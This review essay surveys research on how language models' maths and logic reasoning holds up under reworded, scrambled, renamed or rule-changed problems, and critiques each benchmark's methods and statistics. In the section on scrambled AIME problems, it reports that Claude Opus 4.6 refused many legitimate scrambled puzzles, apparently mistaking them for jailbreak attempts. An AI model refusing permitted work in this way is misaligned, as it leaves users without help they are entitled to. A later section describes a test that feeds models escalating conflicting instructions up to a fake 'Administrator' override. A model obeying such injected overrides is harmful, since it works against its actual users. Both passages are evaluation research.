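The numbers in the new versions were also larger. In the one template that GSM-Symbolic prints in full, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, while the original problem has 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models correctly added numbers of different lengths. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from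 a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter but not how much they mattered overall.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered both objections in a later version of their paper. To address the one about arithmetic, they checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four calculations per problem, that difference would lower the final score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9.

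They replied that whether a model solves a problem it understands should not depend on chance. It should either solve the problem every time or fail every time when only the names change. Gemma 2 9B was not this consistent. They conceded that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics ask whether the average score fell, while the reply is about invariance, which an average does not measure. But a test of invariance still has to compare the changes in a model's answers with those that random error alone would cause.

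Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem do not count as 50 separate problems. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also confirmed that the new versions tend to use larger numbers than the originals. When they adjusted for this, four of the eight effects were no longer significant.

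Długosz and colleagues then changed the style of the eight worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any alternative style. Phi-2's drop disappeared only when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests it had set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

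The other models may also have been affected, because with only 100 templates a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier. The evidence suggests that new names and numbers lowered the scores of some small models, for several different reasons, and that the original paper generalised too far from those results.

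### Smaller numbers, newer models

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) tried to remove the problem of larger numbers by replacing the numbers in each question with other small ones. It kept the sequence of calculations and recomputed the answer. A language model, rather than a person writing a template, turned each question into a formula, worked out which values made sense, and planned the edits to the text. The team then filtered out versions that looked doubtful.

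On altered GSM8K problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) fell by 12 to 26 points. Some drop is expected whenever a test starts from problems that a model has already solved. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more uniform, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

The GSM8K drops are surprisingly large, given that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost almost nothing on GSM-Symbolic, which used human-written templates and larger numbers. Barker and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to GSM8K problems taking more steps and varying more in form. But longer and more varied problems are also harder to convert automatically, and a wrong formula would give a wrong answer key. Either explanation would account for large drops on GSM8K and small ones elsewhere, so the GSM8K drops are weaker evidence of brittleness than their size suggests.

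### Adding an irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

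GPT-4o scored 32 points lower when an extra remark was added to the problems, and o1-preview scored 15 points lower. For some models, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with solutions to other versions of the same problem, without the remark. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples. The researchers took these results as strong evidence that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them.

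However, an added clause leaves the answer unchanged only if it is irrelevant. Another of their problems is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The team intended the donation to be ignored, but a reader could reasonably wonder why it is mentioned. The models that subtracted the donated items may have been answering a different question.

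*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of them. On all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 approved questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

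The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o was one of the models in the original test, the difference comes from the choice of questions, not from two years of progress.

The filter may have removed too much, though. Some of the rejected clauses change the answer, such as one stating that three of a player's baskets were worth two points, not three. Others are only distracting, such as one stating that bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would ignore in a question about this season. Because a language model chose which clauses to keep, it may have discarded some that mislead language models. The second judge, Claude Opus, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drop was negligible on Claude Opus's selection too.

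The approved clauses still include plausible traps, such as a discount for orders of 50 or more when the order is smaller. So *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gives good reason to think that ambiguous wording caused most of the original drop. It can't rule out a small effect, because 117 questions are too few to detect a loss of two or three points.

### New names in harder problems

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested models on problems harder than those in GSM8K. They made five versions of each of the 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. Four of the versions change only the names of variables and other quantities. For example, the formula for the volume of a buoy, V = (5/3)πr²h, changes as follows.

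| Kind of name | V becomes | r becomes | h becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depth |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

These rewrites don't change the mathematics, so the answers stay the same. Across 18 models, descriptive names made no clear difference, while unrelated, misleading and garbled names each lowered scores by a few points. Even with the most harmful kind, the median model lost only 2.1 points.

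Many individual results changed despite the small average change. After renaming, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form. If a model solves half of the originals and then fails 40% of those, it loses 20 points. For its score to fall by only 2 points, it must gain 18 points by solving renamed problems whose originals it missed. Hao and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each version, so they can't tell how many of these changes came from the new names and how many would have occurred on a second attempt at the original.

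The fifth version changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. In the buoy problem, two cones become one and the painted area changes. The solver still writes formulas for area and volume, eliminates a variable, differentiates, checks the endpoints and finds the best ratio of height to radius. The median model's score fell by 10.3 points on these rewrites.

| Model | Original | New setting, same plan | Drop |
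|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% | 14.9 points |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% | 14.6 points |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% | 12.9 points |

The five strongest models lost 10 to 12 points more on these rewrites than on the renamed problems. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of strong models is carrying a plan into a new setting. But some of the loss could come from harder algebra, even when the plan is the same. In the original buoy problem the best ratio is (2/5)√5, while in the rewrite it is the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552. Memorised solutions to the originals could also explain some of the loss, although the team argues that most of the older problems existed only in scanned books.

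A follow-up experiment suggests that the two kinds of failure differ. The team took problems that four models had solved in the original version but missed in a changed one, and gave the models the opening of an expert's solution. This helped when the names had changed, with 90 answers right only with the opening and 28 right only without it. It made no significant difference when the setting had changed. The openings of the models' own earlier correct solutions did not help significantly either. Those solutions used the new names correctly, so the models probably hadn't just lost track of the names. More likely, the expert's opening supplied a useful idea.

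### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than changing names. It rearranges the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without altering the underlying problems. The team used a program to confirm that each rearrangement can be reversed exactly.

| Group | Changes to the text |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | "not not" before numbers and adjectives; words swapped for their opposites; words placed in wrappers such as 3(morning) |
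| Two problems mixed together | alternating lines, words or characters |
| Reversed order | the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word |
| Text laid out on a grid | a zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along rows; up and down columns |

Reversing the letters of each word turns "Amy is in front of Bob" into "ymA si ni tnorf fo boB". For every change except "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt described the change or included a key to the substituted words. It also included an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. People can do this with pen and paper.

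The team tested eight models, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 set to their highest reasoning effort. They gave each proprietary model eight attempts per problem and each open-weight model 16. An answer that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost much more, with Qwen3-30B down 47% and Nemotron-7B down 53%. Substituting words lowered every model's score relatively little. The heavy losses came from reversed text and grids, and some open-weight models scored zero when the test alternated the characters of two problems.

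Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest models, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training led it to treat scrambled text, which people do use to disguise forbidden requests, as an attempt to get around its rules. The refusals would matter to anyone with a legitimate reason to send such text, but they don't measure how well Claude reasons, so its 52% can't be compared with Nemotron's 53%.

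### Does unscrambling text measure reasoning?

A model must recover the text of a scrambled problem before it can do the mathematics. The benchmark grades only the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish between failures at these two steps. Recovering the text is particularly hard for language models because reversing or separating the letters breaks familiar tokens into unfamiliar fragments.

On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. Both versions contain the same mathematics, and the rules for reading them are equally simple. But when text runs along columns, letters that belong together are far apart in the sequence that the model reads. The 34-point difference is therefore a failure of reading rather than of mathematics.

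When the problem text was arranged around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. Golikov and colleagues describe such outputs as unproductive loops. A model that uses most of its token allowance trying to read a problem has few tokens left to solve it.

Failing a scrambled problem does not by itself show that a model's reasoning is brittle, because the model also has to unscramble the text. Following an explicit rule letter by letter can reasonably be called a kind of reasoning, and a model that can't do it has a real limitation, but in a different skill from the one the original problem tests. To separate the two, a tester could also ask each model only to recover the text, then compare scores on the problems it recovered correctly.

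A high score on scrambled problems is easier to interpret than a low one, because it shows that the model could both read and solve the problems. GPT-5.4 solves nearly all the scrambled problems, but this does not rule out memorisation, because a model that unscrambles a public AIME problem recovers the familiar wording.

### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment without scrambling. They gave a model several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, asked it to solve them in order, and scored only the last. The last problem was unchanged, but by the time the model reached it, the context contained its working for the earlier ones.

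All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem. The proprietary models kept more of their accuracy, but the team tested them only on single problems and sequences of four because of the high cost.

The team calls the effect intra-query attention dilution. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The team measured how some of the open-weight models distributed this weight while working on a fourth problem. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of the weight went to the three earlier problems, which were irrelevant to the fourth.

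This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the team did not show that answers improve when a model gives less weight to the earlier problems. A model might also write shorter solutions when it has several problems to solve, and some attempts ran out of tokens before finishing. Whatever the cause, these models did worse on the same problem when it came at the end of a long prompt than when it was given alone.

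### How much remains in the strongest models?

Changing only the names, numbers or wording of school problems lowers models' scores very little. In 2024, GPT-4o's score did not move when the names and numbers changed, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points when given extra clauses that a second model had confirmed as irrelevant. On much harder problems, new variable names lowered the scores of 2025 models by a few points. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on deliberately scrambled text.

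Newer models have since overtaken those. The closest evidence on the newer ones comes from Humanity's First Exam, where rewording alone did little harm and GPT-6.2 Astra made very few errors on the text-only families.

In the Putnam test, strong models had larger losses, of 13 to 15 points, when the setting changed and only the plan of the solution stayed the same. When Hao and colleagues tested a newer model, these rewrites still lowered its score much more than new names did.

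## Do models notice when a small edit changes the solution?

A model that fails a reworded problem is too sensitive to changes that don't matter. A model can also miss a change that does matter and give the familiar solution even though it no longer applies. Researchers test for this second mistake with logic-changing edits, such as the one that left the order of Amy and Cal unknown.

### A famous puzzle made easy

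An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both be 0, which makes their difference 0 as well. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach 0 in steps of 3.

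Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 to 15. Every purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon, so the answer is yes. Finding it takes no proof about differences. A model that recognises the puzzle and repeats the well-known argument gets it wrong.

The team made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles in this way. Leading models of the time did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. Added difficulty can't explain this drop, but the models might also have been bad at the easy reasoning, so the team retold 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on the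 retold puzzles, so the models could often do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them away from it. The retold versions can't rule out that some models took the edit for a typing error and answered the puzzle they thought the user meant.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The strongest models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered puzzles, where they often reproduced the stock solution. Many of the edits change only the answer and keep the structure of the reasoning, so the stock method would still have worked if the models had applied it to the new details.

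The same error occurs in medicine, where a case can include the usual signs of one illness and a small detail that points to another. *MedEinst* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed ordinary cases more accurately than weaker models but had a higher "bias trap rate", 60.9%, on cases with such a detail. The test itself may explain part of that contrast, because a model that doesn't know the usual diagnosis can't be misled by it.

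### One problem, two edits

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits. One version has a simple edit, which leaves the solution method intact, and the other has a hard edit, which is also small but makes the original method fail. Both edits change the answer, so a model gets no credit for remembering the old one. A second annotator checked every new answer. The study did not let models run code, because a brute-force program would have solved many of the problems.

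In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give presentations. The task is to find the chance that the three sit side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

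Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it simplified the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 points |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points |
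| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 24.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 points |

All 18 models in the test did worst on the hard edits. The median model lost less than 2 points on the simple edits, which is consistent with the small losses other researchers found when they changed only names and numbers.

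### Did the models reuse the old method?

The team read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's carried over something from the original problem.

On 56 problems, o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard edit. If 40% of those failures came from reuse, reuse would account for roughly 22 problems, or about 8 points of the 16.5-point drop. But the 40% comes from a sample of only 20, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would put the contribution between about 4 and 13 points.

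Sometimes the model answered the old request rather than reusing the old method. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation. The hard edit changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10. This is one of the test's clearest cases of a missed edit, because the model had already done the harder mathematics.

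Outright copying was less common. Of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers to hard edits, nine matched the answer to the original problem, and for 15 of the 18 models such matches made up less than 10% of wrong answers. With one exception, the working that led to the matching answers also differed from the models' solutions to the original problems.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. On the simple edits, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard edits, o1-mini's score did not change, because it solved 24 new problems but failed 24 that it had solved without the example. The team attributes the losses to models following the example too closely. But some of those answers would probably have changed on a second attempt even without the example, so it probably did not cause all 24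 losses.

### Missing the change or lacking the skill

The simple edits work as a control. Both edited versions are new to the model, stay close to the original text, and have new answers, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the gap between them.

Lower scores on the hard edits can come from difficulty, because the annotators had instructions to make these edits require more advanced skills. They raised the degree of polynomials, replaced small numbers with ones too large for trial and error, and removed symmetries that had simplified the original problems. A model would still lose points even if it noticed every change.

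Separating the two causes would require a third version that puts the same harder mathematics in a setting the model hasn't seen. If a model failed both harder versions, it would lack the skill, but if it failed only the edited original, it would have been following the familiar text. Malek and colleagues had this control for their easy puzzles, but MATH-Perturb has no equivalent. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) varies difficulty deliberately, pairing easy problems with NP-complete ones, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

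### New rules for old games

A rule change that made a puzzle easier would also rule out difficulty as the cause of a lower score. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a variant of Minesweeper. Normally, the number in a cell shows how many mines surround it. In the variant, it shows how many clusters of mines surround it, so three touching mines count as 1 instead of 3. The team revealed extra numbers to keep the solution unique, and a standard constraint-solving program then needed fewer decisions than on ordinary boards, but language models were less accurate.

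That doesn't prove the models overlooked the new rule, since they could have understood it and lost track while applying it. The team thinks the models went wrong in tracing which mines touch, work that a constraint solver's decisions don't include.

Minesweeper is one of ten games in the benchmark, which has 5,250 puzzles. Some puzzles have larger grids or vaguer clues. Others have an altered form or an added rule, such as a Sudoku with letters for digits, or one whose diagonals must also contain every digit. Every model, including GPT-5, scored lower on these variants than on the standard puzzles, although the team tested the closed models on only five puzzles of each type. Larger search spaces lowered scores the most overall, so the overall drop is weak evidence about whether models notice a new rule.

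The team's error analysis is more useful here. With help from GPT-5, they sorted 50 wrong answers from each of four models into six categories.

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The model misread the puzzle or its rules |
| Misapplied method | It understood the puzzle but chose an unsuitable method, often a more common one |
| Brute force | It tried to search through too many possibilities |
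| Factual error | It invented a fact or a logical link partway through |
| Unfaithful answer | It reasoned correctly but gave a different answer |
| Endless repetition | It repeated a passage and never finished |

Of these, misunderstandings and misapplied methods are the errors we would expect from a model that misses a change. They made up about half of the errors of Kimi K2, which had the largest drop of any model and was the only one without a built-in reasoning mode. Factual errors were the most common across the four models. The two stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, were more prone to brute force. Their failures seem to come more from trouble carrying out a long solution than from reusing an old one.

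### Puzzles with no solution

An edit can also make a puzzle unsolvable. Liang and colleagues made 1,350 such puzzles, for instance by adding a clue that contradicts the others or by cutting every route to a destination on a map. The prompt told models how to report that a puzzle was unsolvable.

Models often missed the contradiction and returned clearly wrong answers, which the team calls partial solutions. When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B failed, they had usually either reasoned to a solution they treated as valid or run out of tokens. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1 more often found no solution but gave one anyway, or got stuck repeating themselves.

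Even a correct answer of "unsolvable" needs checking. The two stronger models usually gave a sound reason for it, but the two weaker ones often wrote "unsolvable" because they had failed to find a solution, without showing that none existed. Scoring only final answers counts these responses as correct. Reporting how often a model calls a solvable puzzle unsolvable would help to expose this habit.

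### Impossible premises in word problems

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tests models on unanswerable questions as well as ordinary rewordings. It starts from the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. Six of the seven kinds of change keep the correct answer the same. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model being tested should decline to answer or point out the flaw.

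Each kind of change has five levels. For most kinds, the level depends on how much of the text differs from the original. For conflicting instructions, level 1 is a mild suggestion and level 5 is a supposed override from an "Administrator". A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. For example, o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems, so its collapse point is the first level where it scores below 78.4%.

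| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
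| Unanswerable question | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

The performance of all four models collapsed on conflicting instructions and on unanswerable questions. Conflicting instructions don't change the problem itself, so a model that follows them hasn't missed an edit. It may not have reasoned badly either, because it could reasonably take an instruction that comes with the problem as what the user wants.

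For unanswerable questions, the levels are five different types of flaw, not five strengths of the same one.

| Level | Why the question has no answer | Share of questions that models declined or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | It relies on fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | It refers to something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
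| 5 | Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

The models declined to answer more than 90% of the time when information was missing, so their failure on impossible premises is narrower than a general inability to recognise a bad question. General ability didn't help with impossible premises, as Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four models on the original problems but by far the best at handling these.

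There is a less damning explanation for part of the result. A model can't complete a calculation when a number is missing, but it usually can when a premise is impossible. For example, *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), which found that reasoning models tend to replace unusual conditions with familiar ones, includes a problem that multiplies a number of cards by −3. A model can do that multiplication even though a negative number of cards is impossible. Golsefid's prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged models to treat an absurd premise as make-believe and calculate an answer. We don't know how they would have done with an explicit "unsolvable" option like the one in HardcoreLogic.

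The results are also less certain than the test's full size suggests. Only 389 of the 4,473 tests are unanswerable questions, an average of 78 for each type. GPT-4o mini graded the responses to these questions, including its own, and no human checked a sample of its grades. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Rule changes and the newest models

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Most of its tasks involve handling objects in a simulated three-dimensional world, but it also compared two classic puzzles with versions that had one new rule.

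In the sliding-block puzzle, the model moves vehicles out of the way so that one can escape. Seven of the ten models solved the standard version. Six solved a version in which one vehicle could not reverse, which lengthened the shortest solution from 10 moves to 12. The other puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the modified version, the smallest of the four disks could not move directly between two of the pegs. All ten models solved both versions.

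The Hanoi result is the more informative of the two. The standard puzzle takes 15 moves, but the shortest solution under the new rule takes 17, so the standard solution must break that rule. None of the ten models can have succeeded just by reciting the standard solution. The restricted version may still have been in their training data, and Shi and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out memorisation.

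These puzzles are also more forgiving than MATH-Perturb, which gives a model no warning when it misreads an edited mathematics problem. The sliding-block software checks each move, so a model that starts on the familiar solution is told when a move is illegal and can try something else.

The fall from seven models to six could easily be due to chance, since each model made only one attempt at each version. If we treat the models as independent trials, seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%. The new rule could have made the puzzle much harder for these models, or slightly easier, and the test would probably not have shown it. The totals also don't show how many models solved one version but not the other. A tester would need about 350 independent attempts at each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting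 a real fall from 70% to 60%.

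## Which logical operations cause the most errors?

A model can fail an edited puzzle because it misses the edit, or because it reads the puzzle correctly but draws a faulty inference. Testers use short problems, each depending on a single logical operation, to look for faulty inferences.

| Operation | Given | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converse relation | Amy is in front of Bob. | Is Bob behind Amy? | Yes |
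| Negation | Amy is on duty if Bob is not. Nothing shows that Bob is on duty. | Is Amy on duty? | Yes, if "not" means "nothing shows it"; otherwise cannot tell |
| Order of premises | Bob is in front of Cal. Amy is in front of Bob. | Is Amy in front of Cal? | Yes |
| Syllogism | All cooks are drivers. Some drivers are pilots. | Must some cooks be pilots? | No |
| Checking every option | Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cal. | Which are true? (A) Amy is in front of Cal. (B) Cal is in front of Bob. (C) Bob is behind Amy. | A and C |

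### Sorting failures by type

In their 2026 survey, Song and colleagues classify reasoning failures by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about physical surroundings), informal (from intuition) or formal (in logic, mathematics and code). The three kinds of failure are fundamental failures, which come from the way models are built and affect many tasks; limitations, which affect only one area of use; and robustness problems, in which results change with minor variations in the task. This last kind is close to what we call brittleness.

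The three kinds of failure can overlap. A failure can be both fundamental, which describes its cause, and a robustness problem, which describes a pattern in the results. Song and colleagues describe sensitivity to the order of information as a fundamental failure that shows up as a robustness problem. A model's answers can establish the pattern but not the cause. Most of the logic tests they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models of the same basic design may no longer have a failure that the survey calls fundamental. Their definition of a reasoning failure also includes factual errors, so it covers correct reasoning from a false belief.

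### Converse relations

The survey has little evidence on pairs such as "in front of" and "behind", which it covers in one sentence citing one study from 2023. It gives more space to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that needs "B is A". This is mainly a failure of recall, because the fact is in the training data and not in the prompt. The same model might reverse the statement easily if the prompt contained it.

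The two statements, which Song and colleagues call trivially equivalent, are equivalent only when "is" means "is the same thing as", as in "Paris is the capital of France". By contrast, "every cook is a driver" does not mean that every driver is a cook. Jiang and Zhai's ordering test, which uses converse phrasing, gives more direct evidence on this operation.

### What "not" means

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow the negation semantics that a prompt specifies. A negation semantics is a rule for what "not" means when something hasn't been proved. For example, a court finds a defendant not guilty when nobody proves guilt, but a doctor who has not tested for an infection can't conclude that the patient does not have it.

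Suppose Amy is on duty if Bob is not, and Bob is on duty if Amy is not. The two consistent possibilities are that only Amy is on duty and that only Bob is. Whether Amy is on duty depends on the reading.

| Reading | What it requires | Is Amy on duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | True in at least one consistent possibility | Yes |
| Skeptical | True in every consistent possibility | No |
| Well-founded | Facts outside the loop must settle it; otherwise it is undefined | Undefined |
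| Procedural (SLDNF) | "Not" means that an attempt at proof fails | The attempt never ends |

The team generated 120 sets of rules and used logic solvers to find the right answer under each reading. The last column of the next table comes from a further test, in which the team shuffled the rules.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Procedural | Answer changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
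| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% | 67% |

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on rule sets where all four readings agree, but 30% to 52% where the readings differ. Bao and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble applying the specified reading. But the rule sets where the readings agree contain no loops, so some of the gap may come from difficulty with loops under any reading.

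Even the low scores include some lucky answers. Suppose Amy is on duty if Bob is not, Bob if Cal is not, and Cal if Amy is not. No arrangement satisfies all three rules. The skeptical answer is "yes", because a claim about every possible arrangement is automatically true when there are none. A model that fails to detect the loop can also answer "yes". On 30 rule sets of this kind, two of the open models got 23 and 25 right under the skeptical reading, but only 3 and 2 under the credulous reading, where the answer is "no".

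Much of DeepSeek-R1's low score on the well-founded reading (31%) comes from a different problem, which is how it reported its answers. When the correct answer was "undefined", its written reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but it selected the matching option only 26% of the time.

When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers as each other on all 120 rule sets. Those answers followed a policy that matches none of the four readings, so a user who needs a particular reading has to ask for it.

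### The order of the premises

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time did best when the premises came in the order a proof would use them. Shuffling the premises could lower accuracy by more than 30%, even though the same conclusions follow from them in any order.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on 160 combinations of one of their rule sets and an instruction. They wrote each combination in four orders and counted how often a model's four answers were not all the same. The three open models changed their answers in 54% to 67% of the combinations, and the frontier models in 0% to 15%.

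The 15% belongs to o4-mini, a 2025 model that answered 94.8% of the individual prompts correctly. If its errors had fallen at random, about 19% of the groups would have contained at least one, so its 15% doesn't indicate special sensitivity to order. The open models ran at temperature 0, which leaves little room for random error, so the shuffling probably caused most of their changes. When the team made another harmless change, telling the same rules as three different stories, 23% to 41% of the open models' answers changed.

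The open models in this test have 8 to 32 billion parameters. The results therefore show a difference between small, older models and the strongest ones, but they don't show that open models in general are sensitive to order.

### Syllogisms

In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested seven reasoning models on LogiEval, a set of 6,235 questions from examinations for people, such as the Chinese civil service examination and the American law school admission test. The models scored 79% to 81% overall but only 52% to 73% on the 308 syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements about how categories overlap. The lowest syllogism scores, from Grok 3 and o4-mini, were still well above the 20% expected from random guessing on questions with five options, although the team describes them as near-random.

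The team also built a harder subset by giving every question to a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, three times and keeping the 1,617 questions it mostly got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38% on this subset, and 16% on the 100 syllogisms in it. The team concludes that some reasoning problems persist regardless of model size, but it reports results on the subset for only this one larger model.

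The 38% is not surprising in itself, because selecting questions that one model fails will lower the scores of similar models. The concentration of Gemini's errors is more interesting. Its 70% on all 308 syllogisms amounts to about 92 wrong answers. If it answered the same way in both tests, about 84 of those were among the 100 that the small model missed, and it solved about 96% of the rest. The two models may share a weakness, but questions with wrong answer keys would also look like shared failures, and selecting the questions that a model fails picks these out too.

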